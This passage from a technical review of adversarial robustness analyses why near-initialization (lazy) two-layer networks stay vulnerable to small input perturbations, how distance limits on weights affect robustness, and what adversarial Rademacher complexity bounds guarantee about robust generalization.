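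A rough calculation for 784 inputs traces the weakness to the steep random function the network starts with. Before training, the output has a typical size of 0.7 and a slope of about $\sqrt{784/2}\approx 20$. An attacker can therefore bring the output to zero with a step of about $0.7/20\approx0.036$, which is $1/\sqrt{784}$. Training changes this function little. Each of the $m$ neurons moves by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$, and the formula divides their sum by $\sqrt m$, so the output changes by at most $C_0$. Only on the order of $\sqrt m$ neurons switch between active and inactive, which is too few to flatten the slope.

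The theorem holds for every network within the distance limit, so adversarial training can't help unless the weights move further. Wang and colleagues tested this by adversarially training networks with 1,000 neurons on images of the digits 0 and 1, letting each weight vector move by at most 0.32. Accuracy under attack fell sharply to zero once the allowed perturbation exceeded about $5/\sqrt d$, or 0.18 for full-size images.

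Next they held the budget at 0.2 and relaxed the distance limit. The networks became completely robust to PGD once the limit exceeded about $25/\sqrt m$. For 1,000 neurons this is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's typical starting length of 28. In this experiment, letting the weights move farther made the networks more robust.

The theorem also has a width condition that is hard to meet. The network needs at least $d^{2.4}$ neurons, which is about 9 million for 784 inputs, and at most a constant times $\exp(d^{0.24})$. The proof doesn't specify the constant. If it is 1, no width meets both conditions for images with fewer than about 3 million values. The experiments used 1,000 to 100,000 neurons, so they show the same behaviour outside the range the theorem covers.

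The result doesn't directly apply to the models of Graf and colleagues because it covers two-layer networks with a single output. Wang and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open question. Graf and colleagues also capped each layer's Lipschitz constant, which the theorem does not require.

The constrained networks' distance limit is also much looser relative to their starting weights. In the group norm that these networks use, the lazy network with 1,000 neurons can move at most 316 from starting weights with a norm of about 28,000, or roughly 1%. The limit of 70 in the constrained ResNet18 is about 12% of the approximate starting norm of its widest layers and over 90% of that of its narrowest.

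A network can be robust even if its weights stay close to their initial values during training. The linear approximation that Bombari and colleagues studied describes networks in a similar regime, and with a symmetric activation it becomes robust when it is large enough. One likely reason is that their model outputs zero for every input before training, so it has no steep random initial function to retain.

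### Starting from robust weights

A distance limit keeps a network similar to its reference, which can help if the reference is robust, as it could be when someone fine-tunes an adversarially trained network for a new task. As in the discussion of pruning, changing a layer's weights by $D$ raises its Lipschitz constant by at most the Lipschitz constant of $D$, which is at most the group norm of $D$. A distance limit of 0.1 around the robust weights therefore raises each layer's constant by at most 0.1.

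This guarantee is useful only when the distance limit is tight, because a limit of 70 would allow a layer's Lipschitz constant to rise by up to 70. Even a tight limit restricts only the slope, while robustness on the new task also depends on the logit gaps that fine-tuning produces. A useful experiment would be to fine-tune the same robust network under several distance limits, attack each version and compare the results with those for a random reference.

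### Weight norms and robust generalization

The norm bounds in the first section limit how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. Adversarial Rademacher complexity extends this idea to attacked data. It measures how well the losses of a set of functions can match random signs when an attacker can first change each input.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a bound for functions with outputs between −1 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$. They use the squared error and let an attacker move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\rho$. The worst error at an input comes from either the highest or the lowest value that the function takes within that distance. As the input moves, these two extreme values change no faster than the function itself can, so they too have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$. The loss under attack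 is therefore the larger of two ordinary losses. Taking the larger one costs a factor of 2 and squaring the error a factor of 4, so the adversarial complexity is at most 8 times the ordinary complexity $R(\mathcal F_L)$ of the set of functions. The usual generalization bound then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{test loss}\le\text{training loss}+16\,R(\mathcal F_L)+4\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

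where both losses are under attack.

Low complexity thus guarantees a small gap between the two losses, but the training loss can still be high. A network that ignores its input has a Lipschitz constant of zero and no adversarial examples. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 is about 1% on both training and test images, with or without an attack.

Robustness on the training data does not guarantee robustness on new data either. Suppose a function with $L=1$ fits coin-flip labels of $\pm1$ with a mean squared error of 0.25. With $\rho=0.1$, an attacker can raise the root of this error from 0.5 to at most 0.6, so the training loss under attack is at most 0.36. No function can predict the coin flips on new data, so the loss there is at least 1. More and colleagues prove in general that a smooth function that fits noise has a gap between training and test robustness, which is at least 0.64 in this example.

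Their upper bound is of little practical use for images, because the set of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant is enormous in high dimensions. With $n$ training examples and $d$ input dimensions, the set's complexity falls only about as fast as $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes roughly $2^d$ times as much data. Limiting each layer gives a much smaller set. Peter notes that Xiao and others proved in 2024 that the bound of Bartlett and colleagues for deep networks also applies to adversarial complexity, without the extra factors for width and input dimension in earlier results.

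That bound is closely related to the one Graf and colleagues used, which fell sharply when they constrained the ResNet18. The adversarial version would plausibly fall similarly, but even for the constrained model, their bound was far too large to guarantee anything about the gap. Even if the gap were zero, the constrained model would not be very robust. It classifies only 64% of its clean training images correctly, so its accuracy on those images under attack can't exceed 64%.
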